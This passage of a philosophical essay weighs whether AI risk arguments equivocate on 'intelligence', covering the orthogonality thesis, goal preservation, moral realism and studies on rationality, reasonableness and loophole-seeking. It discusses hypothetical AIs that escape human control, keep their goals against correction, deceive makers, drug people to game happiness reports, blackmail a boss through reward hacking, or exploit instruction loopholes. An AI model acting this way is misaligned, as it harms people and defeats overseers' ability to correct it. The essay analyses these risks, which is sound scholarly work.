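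Müller and Cannon argue that the risk argument is invalid if it uses "intelligence" in two senses, and that using one sense throughout makes one of the premises false or at least unsupported. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second fails, because a generally intelligent machine could reconsider its goals. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first fails, because a merely instrumental machine would be too limited to escape human control.

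For the first half of this dilemma, Müller and Cannon point to people, who could give up even a goal like counting sand. A defender of the thesis might say that intelligent agents can't or don't reflect on their goals, that they never revise them after reflecting, or that they don't act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

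This shows that an intelligent being can revise its goals, but the orthogonality thesis would be false only if intelligent beings had to revise the bad ones. People aren't good evidence for that, because equally clever people can reflect for decades and still keep very different goals, including terrible ones.

### A soldier, a general and a Go program

For the second half, Müller and Cannon point out that programs such as AlphaGo already play Go at a superhuman level without endangering anybody. These programs have no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that infers it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans to interfere. To infer this, the computer has to go from considering only chess moves to considering everything that might affect its results. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame,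 where a frame is whatever a system treats as relevant to its problem.

They compare two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine would need the general's abilities to threaten humanity, and they ask why a machine that could rethink its problem so broadly would not also question its own goal.

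But the general in this example never questions the war. She gives up a battle because winning it was only a means to victory, so she has revised an instrumental goal and kept her final one. She might come to doubt that the war is just, but she doesn't need that doubt to be a good general. The example therefore shows that an agent can widen its frame considerably without changing its final goal.

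Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program whose only goal is to win. They list 14 thoughts it might have. On their reading of the risk argument, the program can have only the first four. The table paraphrases some of the 14.

| Thoughts available to the program | Thoughts not available to it |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by playing well is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
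| I can't win if someone turns me off. | It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |

They find this division arbitrary. A program that understands people well enough to bribe them should also be able to understand promises.

### Häggström's four cases

Häggström (2021), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied two months after the paper appeared online. The reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through the four things a defender of the thesis might say.

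The first is that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals. He rejects this because a superintelligence can, by definition, do any kind of thinking that humans can.

The second is that it would be able to reflect but wouldn't. In Häggström's view, a superintelligence would think about its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent. He is unsure how often it would think about its final goal. People seem to consider their lives more than other animals do, so a more intelligent being might reflect even more, but how often it does so could also depend on how engineers design it.

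The third is that it would reflect but not revise its final goal. He thinks this is nearly always what would happen.

The fourth is that it would revise its goal but not act on the new one. He rejects this as well, because AI research defines a system's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. His answer depends on that definition. If a machine concludes that it ought to protect ecosystems but keeps making paperclips, someone who uses "goal" for what the machine thinks it should pursue could call this the fourth case. Häggström would count it as the third, since the machine is still acting to make paperclips, though the two would agree about what the machine does.

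### Why a machine would usually keep its goal

Häggström defends the third case with the goal-preservation argument, which Omohundro and Bostrom had made before him. He imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would almost certainly lead to fewer, so it doesn't switch.

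The philosopher Leonard Dung gives an everyday example in a summary of his work on the subject. If he wants his football team to win, losing that desire would be bad for the goal, because he might then join the opposing team.

The same reasoning applies to system I from the example of the designers and the daily happiness forms. System I ranked plans by the reports, so drugging everyone scored 100 and improving living conditions scored 70. Suppose it considers adopting the designers' ranking, which would lead it to improve living conditions. It compares the two futures by the reports, because that is how it ranks things now.

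| Situation | Reports if I keeps its ranking | Reports if I adopts the designers' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The designers can't stop it | 100 | 70 |
| The designers can read its ranking and will halt it unless the ranking changes | 0 | 70 |

I keeps its ranking in the first situation and gives it up in the second. Häggström gives a more colourful example of the second kind. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and reads its code. If the machine refuses to change its goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

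*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to separate two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak version holds only that more or less any such pair can go together in some environment. The captured machine is a counterexample to the strong version but not to the weak one. It also gives little support to Müller and Cannon, because the machine gives up its goal under threat, without ever judging it to be a poor one.

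The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better.

This answer is too convenient because it lets a defender attribute any change of final goal to a deeper goal that was there all along, so no observation could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Häggström concedes later in the same paper that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

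Some critics made much the same argument about people in an online discussion with the 2021 paper's two authors. They argued that a person who gives up counting sand has only dropped an instrumental goal, perhaps one she adopted to please her parents. The authors replied that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and that perhaps some goal did have to stay fixed for anyone to judge anything.

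The goal-preservation argument is strongest for a machine that makes every choice, including whether to change itself, by judging the expected results against its present goal. It is weaker for a machine that doesn't choose this way, or whose goals shift during learning without its deciding to change them. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want, whereas his paperclip machine knows clearly what it wants. That may be true of people, but engineers could build machines whose goals are just as unclear.

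### Considering a thought and concluding that it is true

Häggström finds two meanings in the claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go program. It could mean that the program can't consider whether a statement is true, or that it can consider the statement but won't conclude that it is true. Under the first meaning, the list of forbidden thoughts is wrong, because a superintelligence can consider anything that a human can.

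If it means the second, the list is not strange. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions. Häggström applies this to one of the ten excluded thoughts, that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. The program's utility is the number of games it wins. If killing everyone left that number unchanged, doing so would have zero utility, and the program would be right to reject the statement.

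But "utility" is ambiguous here too. In the online discussion, the two authors explained that by overall utility in their list they meant pleasure and pain, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham did. In that sense, killing everyone might well have negative utility, and an intelligent program could find this out. Häggström, who also considers this reading, thinks the program could conclude that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, or break the Ten Commandments, and still do it because its goal concerns only Go. Once both sides specify which utility they mean, they can agree about what the program would believe, but they still disagree about whether those beliefs would change what it does.

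The authors also said online that they read the orthogonality thesis as implying that an agent can't even consider whether a world of pleasure is better than a world of pain. A critic replied that the thesis doesn't limit what an agent can consider, only what must motivate it. The critic is right, since Bostrom's statement of the thesis covers intelligence and final goals, not what an agent can think about.

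Another critic tried to show what it would be like to have the program's priorities. In the critic's example, you are certain that the people around you are unconscious simulations and that all real people are in secret prisons. Their captors will free them if white wins a particular game of Go and torture them for ever if black wins. You would bribe the simulated person playing black to lose, without worrying about honour, though you would understand honour as well as you do now.

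### If general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence

One reply to the charge of equivocation is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the orthogonality thesis seems to apply to a superintelligence that has both. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and answer that the thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part.

They are right about the logic. A vehicle of any weight can lack an engine, and every car has a weight. It doesn't follow that a car can lack an engine, because being a car involves more than having a weight. In the same way, instrumental intelligence may be compatible with every goal while general intelligence is not, if something else in general intelligence rules some goals out.

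The charge succeeds against the argument as written. Whether it applies more broadly depends on what the "something else" is.

| What "intelligence" covers | Could the machine escape human control? | Could it have more or less any final goal? |
|---|---|---|
| finding means on a Go board | no | yes |
| finding means anywhere in the world | probably, if it is good enough | yes, unless widening its frame makes it revise its goal |
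| also being able to judge its ends | probably | yes, unless the ability makes it revise them |
| also being disposed to revise ends it can't justify | probably | no, if some ends can't be justified |

Häggström defends the argument using the second row, because he thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His paperclip machine widens its frame as far as anyone could ask, and even considers giving up its goal, but all of its reasoning serves making paperclips. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as a separate kind.

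The authors' online comments suggest how they would respond. They said that instrumental intelligence by itself would be very limited, and that a machine general enough to threaten humanity would be too general for the orthogonality thesis to hold. They also complained that people who rely on instrumental intelligence should explain more fully what it would amount to in the machines engineers are actually building. That complaint is fair, but the authors haven't shown that a wide enough search for means turns into an evaluation of ends, even with their example of the general.

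In the third row, the machine can judge its ends, and in the fourth it is also disposed to revise them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence implies that the machine would be better than any human at arguing about ethics, so it includes the ability but not the disposition. Müller and Cannon need both for the second premise to be false.

Müller and Cannon could make the disposition part of the definition of general intelligence, but that wouldn't make people any safer from a brilliant planner that lacked it. They come close to saying so. They conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't count this as a risk from superintelligence. They also admit that they may have made a mistake, and say that existential risk from AI is worth investigating.

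In the online discussion, the authors restated the argument in a form that avoids the equivocation:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is both out of human control and able to have any goal, then AI poses an existential risk.
2. There is such a prospect.
3. Therefore, AI poses an existential risk.

This version is valid because both properties belong to the same machine. The authors still doubt whether one machine could have both, but that is a question about minds that would remain even if nobody used the word "intelligence".

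The argument can also work with weaker premises than those in their reconstruction. A critic pointed out that most people who worry about AI say that it could escape human control, while the first premise is that it would. One of the authors agreed that the stronger claim might be unnecessary and that the argument would then have a different structure. The second premise could be weaker too. A superintelligence doesn't have to be able to have every possible goal to be dangerous, as long as it could have a harmful one. Even if reflection reliably eliminated goals like counting sand or making paperclips, some harmful goals might remain.

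*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws much the same distinction. It uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. It rejects the view that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data, partly because that view would make the orthogonality thesis false. This argument won't persuade anyone who already doubts the thesis. Using two words prevents the equivocation but leaves open whether a machine that became intelligent enough would also become wise.

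### Moral knowledge without a reason to act on it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung concedes to the critics that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers. He thinks it could probably reconsider its goals too, but that, by the goal-preservation argument, it would usually have no reason to change them.

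Müller and Cannon had considered a similar idea as a way to repair the risk argument. They allowed that a machine might see that its goals were wrong and still lack any motivation to change them, but they thought that anyone who said this would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Dung takes that claim to be the orthogonality thesis itself, which is that final goals, though not necessarily moral reasoning, are independent of intelligence. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the thesis means, and Dung's reading is closer to Bostrom's wording.

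Dung faces a harder objection from the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other, citing evidence that includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a machine that learned to respond well to the facts would tend to become sensitive to ethical considerations too, and engineers couldn't easily remove that sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated, because Railton doesn't say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, but it would make one much less likely.

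Dung gives Railton the same answer, that a moral ability is not a moral motive. This works if Railton has shown only that the abilities develop together. It works less well if Railton's phrase "responsive to ethically relevant features" means that the machine acts on those features. Railton would then be making a prediction about motives, and only evidence about how minds learn could show whether he is right.

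Dung's summary also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. The regime had dismissed many of those scientists because they were Jewish, which gave them other reasons to oppose it, and all of them had grown up with human motives.

People seem to change their final goals, and Dung has two explanations for why a superintelligence might not. One is that people's final goals are actually basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This is doubtful, because people go on hunger strikes and die for causes. The other is that an AI system may get its final goals from a process unrelated to its reasoning. This explanation is better, but it is a claim about how engineers build AI.

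### Moral realism and internalism

Häggström describes three philosophical claims that together would defeat most of his own argument. Moral realism holds that there are objective truths about right and wrong. Moral cognitivism, in the sense he needs, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them. Moral internalism holds that any such agent that knows what is right will be moved to do it. If all three were true in the required form, the paperclip machine would discover that killing everyone was wrong and would stop. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it.

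Moral realism isn't enough on its own. A machine might still turn everyone into paperclips if nobody could discover the moral truths, or if the machine could know them and not care.

Many philosophers accept at least part of the combination. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, and 45 per cent favoured the opposing view, externalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

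Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Dung argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't make it safe. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory, as a professor of ethics could, but don't care about it at all. Strong internalists don't deny that such people can exist. They hold that an amoralist who says killing is wrong isn't sincerely making a moral judgement, because a sincere one would have motivated her.

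According to strong internalism, a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips likewise never really judged that killing was wrong. Dung remarks that "this is not comforting." On his reading, internalism is a criterion for what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't imply that an intelligent machine will make any. To defend the optimistic conclusion, someone would have to show that enough intelligence guarantees sincere moral judgements, including the motivation to act on them, and that greater theoretical understanding is impossible without them.

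The optimists would also need the moral truths to favour human survival. Häggström recalls Bostrom supposing that pleasure is the only objective good. A moral superintelligence would then have a reason to convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests leaving the Milky Way to humans and converting the rest of the universe.

Häggström doesn't claim to know that at least one of the three claims is false, and he says that uncertainty about them lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that all three claims are true, and that the risk of extinction is zero if they are and 10 per cent if they aren't. She should then put the overall risk at 5 per cent.

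He also describes an intermediate possibility that Armstrong suggested to him. A machine that kept revising its goal might eventually settle on one of several stable goals, some much better for people than others. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is right, on only one. In the intermediate case, the machine's starting goal would determine which one it settled on, so engineers would have to choose the starting goal carefully.

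### Intelligence that comes with values

Dung thinks that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that certain final goals are necessary for having or learning certain abilities. Current AI gives him some reason to doubt that they are, because engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a sophisticated system on almost any reward function, even a silly one, as long as the rewards aren't too rare for it to learn from.

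He assumes too quickly that the reward function determines the system's final goal. The robot that learned to put mugs beside lamps acquired a goal that differed from its reward. But that robot still combined competence with a goal nobody wanted, so the example doesn't weaken his main point. He also leaves open whether engineers could use an arbitrary reward to train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, and whether his argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

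In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026), of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes the kind of argument that Dung asks for. The argument starts from the number of possibilities an agent faces. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could evaluate them all, so an intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant.

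Animals rely on values to pick out what is relevant. Pain and bitter tastes direct their attention to things that could injure or poison them, and their eyes pick out food and danger from neutral detail. Knowledge and values evolved together, so Heylighen calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict human writing. He thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest using human flesh as a raw material. A machine that cared only about paperclips would lose this sense of relevance and be overwhelmed by possibilities.

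Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that can tell what is relevant would fail to see that ethics is relevant. Heylighen goes further, because he thinks a machine needs values before it can tell what is relevant.

But the values an animal needs are its own. The values in a wolf's perception help it find sheep, and the argument about relevance doesn't require the wolf to value what the sheep value. Heylighen shows that a system can't check every possibility, but a system with a single goal doesn't have to. A paperclip machine could learn to notice whatever affects paperclips, much as Go programs cope with an enormous number of possible games by learning which moves are promising, without any human morality.

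His argument about language models is more promising, because it depends on where they learn their sense of relevance. If a system learns about the world from people's writing, its knowledge and values may be hard to separate, and engineers may struggle to give it an arbitrary goal without making it less capable. That would link intelligence to values in one kind of machine, though machines built in other ways might lack this link.

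Even so, Heylighen doesn't think the link is reliable enough to do without safeguards. He thinks the texts a model learns from are highly unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft, but a lot of crime fiction contains them. He also accepts that reward hacking is a real problem. In one of his examples, an AI trying to help a user who is about to lose his job looks for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss. Heylighen thinks developers can prevent this by training the system to refuse.

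## What people ordinarily mean by intelligent, rational and reasonable

Loosemore complained that his opponents had redefined intelligence, and Pinker said that intelligence includes interpreting a speaker's intentions. Both relied on the word's ordinary meaning, which psychologists have studied since at least 1980. The findings give the two men some support, but less than their arguments needed.

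### Social competence

Robert Sternberg's *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980) reports three experiments on how experts and laypeople understand the word "intelligence". For one of them, researchers asked people in a college library, a supermarket and a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence or of a related term. According to *On Human Intelligence*, Sternberg and his colleagues found in 1981 that Americans' idea of intelligence had three main components: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence.

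Practical problem solving is close to instrumental competence, and a machine that makes plans involving people would need verbal ability too. Loosemore and Pinker would point to social competence. Legg and Hutter's measure gives it no extra weight, so on this evidence Loosemore is closer to common American speech than they are. But "social competence" can mean either skill at reading and handling people or a habit of treating them well. A con artist has plenty of the skill but treats people badly, and the same would be true of a machine that understood its makers and deceived them.

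Loosemore wanted to start from how seven billion people use the word, but they don't all use it the same way. *On Human Intelligence* also describes a 1994 study of Chinese conceptions by Chen, which found three components (nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory), none of them social. Another study of Chinese conceptions found components including intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. The differences may come from the groups studied, the methods or the dates.

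Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human Abilities* compares what experts emphasized at two symposia on intelligence, in 1921 and 1986. In 1921 they stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment. In 1986 they still stressed both, but some added metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. Metacognition is the closest either symposium comes to the reflective reasonableness that Müller and Cannon include in general intelligence, but it isn't very close, because a machine could monitor its own reasoning, catching errors and wasted effort, just to make more paperclips.

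### Rational people and reasonable people

English speakers already distinguish "rational" from "reasonable", and that distinction covers part of what the sides are arguing about. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked 239 online workers to list the first three characteristics that came to mind for people who behave rationally and for people who behave reasonably. Participants often described rational people as reasonable and reasonable people as rational, and they called both thoughtful, calm and intelligent. But they mentioned logic and suppressed emotion more often for rational people, and honesty, kindness and fairness more often for reasonable people.

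Two coders who did not know the hypothesis then sorted the answers by theme. Words about intelligence came up significantly more often for rational people. This slightly favours Bostrom, since it links intelligence more closely to logic than to kindness. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody asked the participants what "intelligent" means.

Another 241 people rated how well various behaviours fitted each sort of person. They expected a rational person to search all the alternatives for the best one, and a reasonable person to be more willing to settle for an acceptable one. The ordinary idea of rationality therefore looks a lot like maximising expected utility. A collection of more than five billion words of news has traces of the same idea. Writers were more likely to use "the" for a rational decision or action, as if there were only one, and "a" for a reasonable one.

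Settling for an acceptable option would not by itself make a machine safe. In the example of the daily happiness reports, better living conditions scored 70 and drugging everyone scored 100. A machine that accepts any plan scoring at least 70 might choose better living conditions, but it could also choose to drug everyone.

The participants also expected reasonable people to care about others. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has to accept it. Across three experiments, people expected a reasonable player to share between 7 and 20 per cent more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, and 190 expected a rational person to.

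Participants distinguished being reasonable from being kind. When one player had cooperated and the other had betrayed him, participants thought it reasonable, though not kind, for the betrayed player to retaliate in the next round.

Grossmann and colleagues repeated two of their tests in Pakistan, with about 600 bankers, street merchants and villagers who mostly bartered. People there drew a similar distinction and again expected reasonable people to share more. The gap in expected sharing was clear among the merchants and villagers, but among the bankers it was small enough to be due to chance.

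People who use the words this way could consistently call system I, which drugged everyone for the sake of the reports, both rational and unreasonable. But "reasonable" in these studies mostly means fair to others and attentive to circumstances, which differs from interpretive reasonableness. For example, an assistant who is told to overcharge a customer and understands exactly what her boss wants may be fairer if she refuses.

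In economic games, negotiations, legal disputes and management decisions, participants also tended to prefer a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other party. If buyers choose AI systems the same way, they may not always pay for the reasonableness that everyone else would like those systems to have.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Simon Myers and Jim Everett asked more directly whether people expect an intelligent machine to be moral. They ran nine preregistered studies in the UK, with a total of 3,895 participants.

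In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had tested Tom or the AI and found extremely high or very low intelligence, defined as the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems. Others read that the experts had found extremely high or very low morality. Readers expected the highly intelligent man or AI to be more moral. They also inferred intelligence from morality, and thought an immoral Tom particularly unintelligent. This may partly explain why a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip seems stupid to so many people, even if its inventor says it plans well.

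This broad definition leaves room for moral understanding, so the result could simply reflect what participants included in "intelligence". In three later studies, Myers and Everett therefore asked participants to think only of the ability to achieve "whatever goal" Tom or the AI was working towards. They defined high intelligence as achieving goals more competently, creatively and effectively, which is almost word for word a definition of instrumental competence.

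They also divided morality into competence and motivation. The competence questions covered how well Tom or the AI knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could explain why an action was right or wrong. The motivation questions covered concern to avoid harm, motivation to help others, and fairness. System I would do well on competence and badly on motivation.

In the last study, 365 people read that a breakthrough had raised Tom or the AI from very low intelligence to superintelligence. They used a slider to rate how much this would change each trait, from −50 (a drastic reduction) to +50 (a drastic increase). The table gives the average expected change in standard deviations, so 1 means the average change was as large as the typical spread of people's answers.

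| Trait | Expected rise for the AI | Expected rise for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The participants' expectation that the AI would become more morally competent is easy to defend, since a very capable agent would probably find it useful to know what people approve of. But they also expected it to care more about people, even though the breakthrough had only made it better at achieving its goals.

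If they kept to the definition of "intelligence", they believed that an agent who gets better at achieving goals also tends to acquire kinder ones. If that belief is mistaken, the mistake is not about what the word means, since two people could agree on the meaning and still disagree about the belief.

Participants may not have kept to the survey's definition, since people may find it hard to set aside a word's usual meaning. One of the three motivation questions asked whether Tom or the AI was unbiased and impartial, which some may have taken as a question about accuracy. Or participants may have assumed that the developers of a powerful AI would make sure it behaved well. Myers and Everett doubt this last explanation, because people drew the same inference about Tom, who had no developers, and because the breakthrough in the story affected only intelligence.

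The participants expected the superintelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, perhaps because they thought it would mean well but could do more harm if it didn't. In an earlier study with a similar story, the perceived danger from the AI fell slightly, so the results on danger are much less consistent than those on morality.

These participants may not disagree with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because they were saying what they would expect and the thesis is only about what is possible. Myers and Everett point out that the thesis allows intelligence and good behaviour to go together in practice. They cite evidence that more capable AI models now tend to match human moral intuitions better, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, the public's expectation is roughly correct at present but would be wrong about a capable model without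 that training. Asking more people about OmegaAI would not show whether Myers and Everett are right.

### Doing what was said

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, once told a child to put a tablet down, and the child set it on a table and went on watching videos (Scientific American, *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'*). Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) studied this kind of behaviour, where someone understands a request but follows only its literal wording, in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*.

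In a survey of 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18, the parents reported that 60 per cent of the children exploited loopholes or had done so in the past. One child who had to "do some reading" read a sentence. Another, ordered to stop jumping on that couch, moved to the other couch. Children who had since stopped exploiting loopholes had, on average, started at five or six, done it most at seven or eight and tapered off at nine or ten.

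Parents can't always tell a loophole from an honest mistake. Some reported loopholes in two-year-olds, but Bridgers and colleagues think these children had more likely misunderstood. Children themselves recognise this difference between indifference and misreading. A nine-year-old was asked about a boy who had been told to stop playing on his Xbox and had picked up a PlayStation. The child said the boy would be in no trouble if he was confused, and in a little trouble if he was doing it on purpose.

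Exploiting a loophole takes more understanding than obeying. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), which applies this research to AI, lists what an agent has to do: represent its own goals, infer the other person's, recognise that they conflict, and recognise that the instruction is ambiguous. Suppose someone who wants to keep all his gold rings has to give away "some", and he hands over one. He has to know that the other person expected several, or he wouldn't need the loophole.

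Bridgers and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, an account of how people do this. The listener works out what the speaker wants and sees that doing it would have some downside for her. She then looks through the other things the words could mean for one that suits her better. For example, a girl whose mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor might pile all her toys on the bed. With invented numbers, the girl's choice might look like this.

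| What she does | Value of keeping the toys out | Cost of getting into trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| puts the toys away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leaves them on the floor | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| piles them on the bed | 5 | 3 | 2 |

She understands her mother equally well in all three rows. If she also wanted a tidy room, and a heap on the bed lowered that option's value to her by 4, the bed would be worth −2 and she would put the toys away, because what she wants would have changed.

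Some evidence supports the last row, where using a loophole brings less trouble than refusing. Bridgers and colleagues gave 55 adults short stories in which a child complied, refused or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to get the child into about 0.65 points less trouble than refusing, and they thought it funnier. Twenty children aged four to ten also expected less trouble, though that was only a pilot study.

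Loopholes lose their advantage over refusal when the request is a moral one. *Skirting the Sacred* describes an experiment in which 360 people judged loopholes more leniently than refusal in neutral situations, but as harshly as refusal in moral ones. In the table, that would raise the penalty for the bed from 3 to 8, and the girl would do better to tidy up.

These studies show that people can grasp an intention without being guided by it, and that many start doing so by the age of six. They are better evidence of this than the example of contraception, because parents really do have intentions. They also count against Pinker's view that only a foolish machine would follow the letter of an instruction. People often call someone clever for doing this, even when he is being a nuisance, and some parents in the survey put their children's loopholes down to "added brainpower".

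But a child with a loophole is only partly like system I. She uses the wording of the request as an excuse and doesn't care about it for its own sake. System I raises the happiness reports because that is how it ranks outcomes, and would do so without an excuse. Children also have wants that their parents never chose, while engineers have far more influence over what a machine will want. Bridgers and colleagues caution that the machines of 2021 did not misunderstand people on purpose.

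Adults exploit loopholes too, and not always selfishly. *Loopholes*, a later paper from the same line of research, opens with a Cossack cavalry unit whose officers ordered it to block a march of several thousand mill workers during the Russian revolution of 1917. The Cossacks lined up their horses across the road and stayed still while the marchers ducked underneath. They knew what their officers meant. A machine that always did what its makers meant would have stopped the march, but most people would probably be glad that these soldiers kept to the letter of their orders, because a similar standoff twelve years earlier had ended in bloodshed.

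### Whether a technical definition has to follow common speech

Loosemore was partly right about how people use the word "intelligent", but ordinary usage doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute. Many Americans include social competence in intelligence, and British participants expected an intelligent machine to be moral. But people also associate intelligence with cold logic, and they can admire the cleverness of someone who defeats the point of a request.

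A technical term doesn't have to match the everyday meaning of the word. In physics, a porter who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work, and this use of "work" is harmless because nobody concludes from it that he shouldn't be paid. Bostrom's use of "intelligence" is likewise acceptable as long as he draws no conclusion that depends on the everyday meaning. Müller and Cannon complained that the argument for AI risk does draw such a conclusion. Loosemore can keep the everyday meaning, but he would then have to show that any machine able to overpower people would be intelligent in that sense, which no survey can show.

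A technical definition of intelligence can still be a poor choice for a public argument. When Myers and Everett gave people a definition that left out good motives, people inferred good motives anyway. Using the word "superintelligence" to warn the public may therefore reassure some people. Armstrong's suggested term, "efficiency", might avoid this. But Myers and Everett used the word "intelligence" even in the studies that narrowed its meaning, so their results can't show whether people were responding to the word or to the ability it described. Giving half the participants the same description without the word would help to find out.

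## What remains in dispute when both words are removed

Taking a word away can also show whether two people disagree about anything besides its meaning. Chalmers described this test in 2011 and called it the method of elimination.

1. Bar the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Using the words that remain, look for something the two people still disagree about that was part of the original argument.
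3. If there is such a disagreement, and it isn't about words either, the original argument had some substance. If there is none, the argument was probably only verbal.

Two people arguing over whether a man is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed anyone. In another of Chalmers's examples, the narrator of *Moby-Dick* says that the whale is a fish, but one with lungs and warm blood, unlike other fish. He and a biologist would have nothing left to argue about if they stopped using the word "fish".

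When people define a word differently, Chalmers gives each definition its own label. Suppose one person defines freedom as the ability to do what you want, and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate source of your own choices. These become freedom(1) and freedom(2). The two people may then find that they have a real disagreement about whether anyone needs freedom(2) to deserve blame. If they agree about everything except which of the two is *really* freedom, Chalmers says the remaining question is only about how to use the word. Müller and Cannon used the same device when they split intelligence into a general and an instrumental kind.

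### Where the test runs out

The replacement words can be ambiguous too, so the test often needs repeating. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, the machine will understand its programmers' protests but "just won't care". Here "care" replaces "goal" and is no clearer.

A disagreement can be real even when people have no other words to state it in. A Kantian, who judges actions by moral rules, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results, may agree on every fact about a lie told to save a friend and still disagree about whether it was right. If they can't say "right", they can say that the liar ought or ought not to have lied, but without any moral words they can't state their disagreement. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, meaning a real rather than verbal dispute that nobody can put in more basic terms. He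 thinks such disputes are rare.

The two sides can also agree in words only. Pinker and Bostrom could both say that an intelligent machine will be good at achieving its goal. That is reassuring if the goal is what people asked for, as Pinker assumes when he discusses the dam, while Bostrom means it as a warning because he takes the goal to be the formula in the machine.

*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words carefully. Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Loosemore argued largely in emails and comment threads, where people are less careful, so confusion over words is more plausible in their case than in the papers by Müller and Cannon and by Häggström.

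### Arguing about how to use a word

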